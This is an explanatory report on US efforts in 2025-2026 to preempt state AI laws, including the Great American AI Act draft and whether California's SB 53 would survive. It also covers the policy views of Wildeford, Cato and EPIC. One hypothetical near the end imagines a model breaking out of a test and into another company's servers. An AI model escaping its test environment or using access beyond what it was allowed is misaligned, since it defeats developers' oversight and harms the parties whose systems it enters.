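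The threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, although legislators from both parties kept introducing them elsewhere. On 20 March the White House released the legislative framework that the order had called for, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). The framework had no force over state laws unless Congress enacted it.

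### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Frontier developers would have to report to the federal government and undergo third-party audits, and could face civil penalties for violations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Whistleblowers would get federal protection.

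Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*, a news report based on anonymous sources, described disputes among lawmakers over whether to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and how soon states could regulate again. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether federal vetting of models should be compulsory. That same week, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review.

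The draft fits Wildeford's known views much better than the 2025 moratorium does. It would have outside auditors check companies he does not trust to check themselves. If Congress had passed it in 2026, the limit on state laws would have ended in 2029, around the start of his forecast range for automated science. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Wildeford's view of the draft might depend largely on whether federal investigators could compel evidence after an accident.

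### Would SB 53 have survived?

If the House version of the moratorium had become law in July 2025, California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but it could not have enforced the law's main duties until 2035. The ban covered laws that specifically target AI models, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, and SB 53 does. An exception for generally applicable laws would have saved California's older whistleblower protections, which cover workers in every industry. SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster would probably have survived too, because it does not regulate anyone.

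Under the Senate version, California could have enforced SB 53 if it turned down the broadband money, though senators disagreed about whether states would risk only their share of the new $500 million or older grants as well. Blackburn's exemptions would not have covered SB 53, which is about catastrophic risks rather than child safety or people's likenesses.

The 2026 draft would probably override at least part of SB 53 too. SB 53's safety frameworks and risk assessments concern how companies develop models, and the news report listed California's law among those the draft would override. If Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027 and it took effect at once, California could not enforce these duties again until 2030. Obernolte and Trahan could still narrow the wording before introducing a bill, so some parts of SB 53 might remain enforceable.

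The difference between the two proposals would matter if a model broke out of a test and into another company's servers. Under the 2025 moratorium, California could not have punished the developer for ignoring its published safeguards, and no federal frontier AI law would have replaced SB 53. Under the 2026 draft, an outside auditor might discover the failure. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, also defines "critical safety incident", the term SB 53 uses for events that companies must report. Developers could end up with stricter duties than under SB 53 if federal officials enforced them.

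### The dispute in late 2026

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. Knapp argued in August that developers and federal agencies needed clear rules. Congress could impose federal duties and leave state laws in place, which would also fit Wildeford's known views. But many technology companies most want Congress to override state laws, and they would have less reason to support a federal law that didn't.

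The November elections made a bargain more attractive but harder to strike. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but that any bill would have to survive a possible veto from Trump. Londono saw this as a chance for light regulation. The privacy group EPIC, which had fought every attempt at preemption since December 2025, maintained that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that EPIC's head, Alan Butler, was still debating the issue with a Utah lawmaker and a technology industry representative in early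 December.
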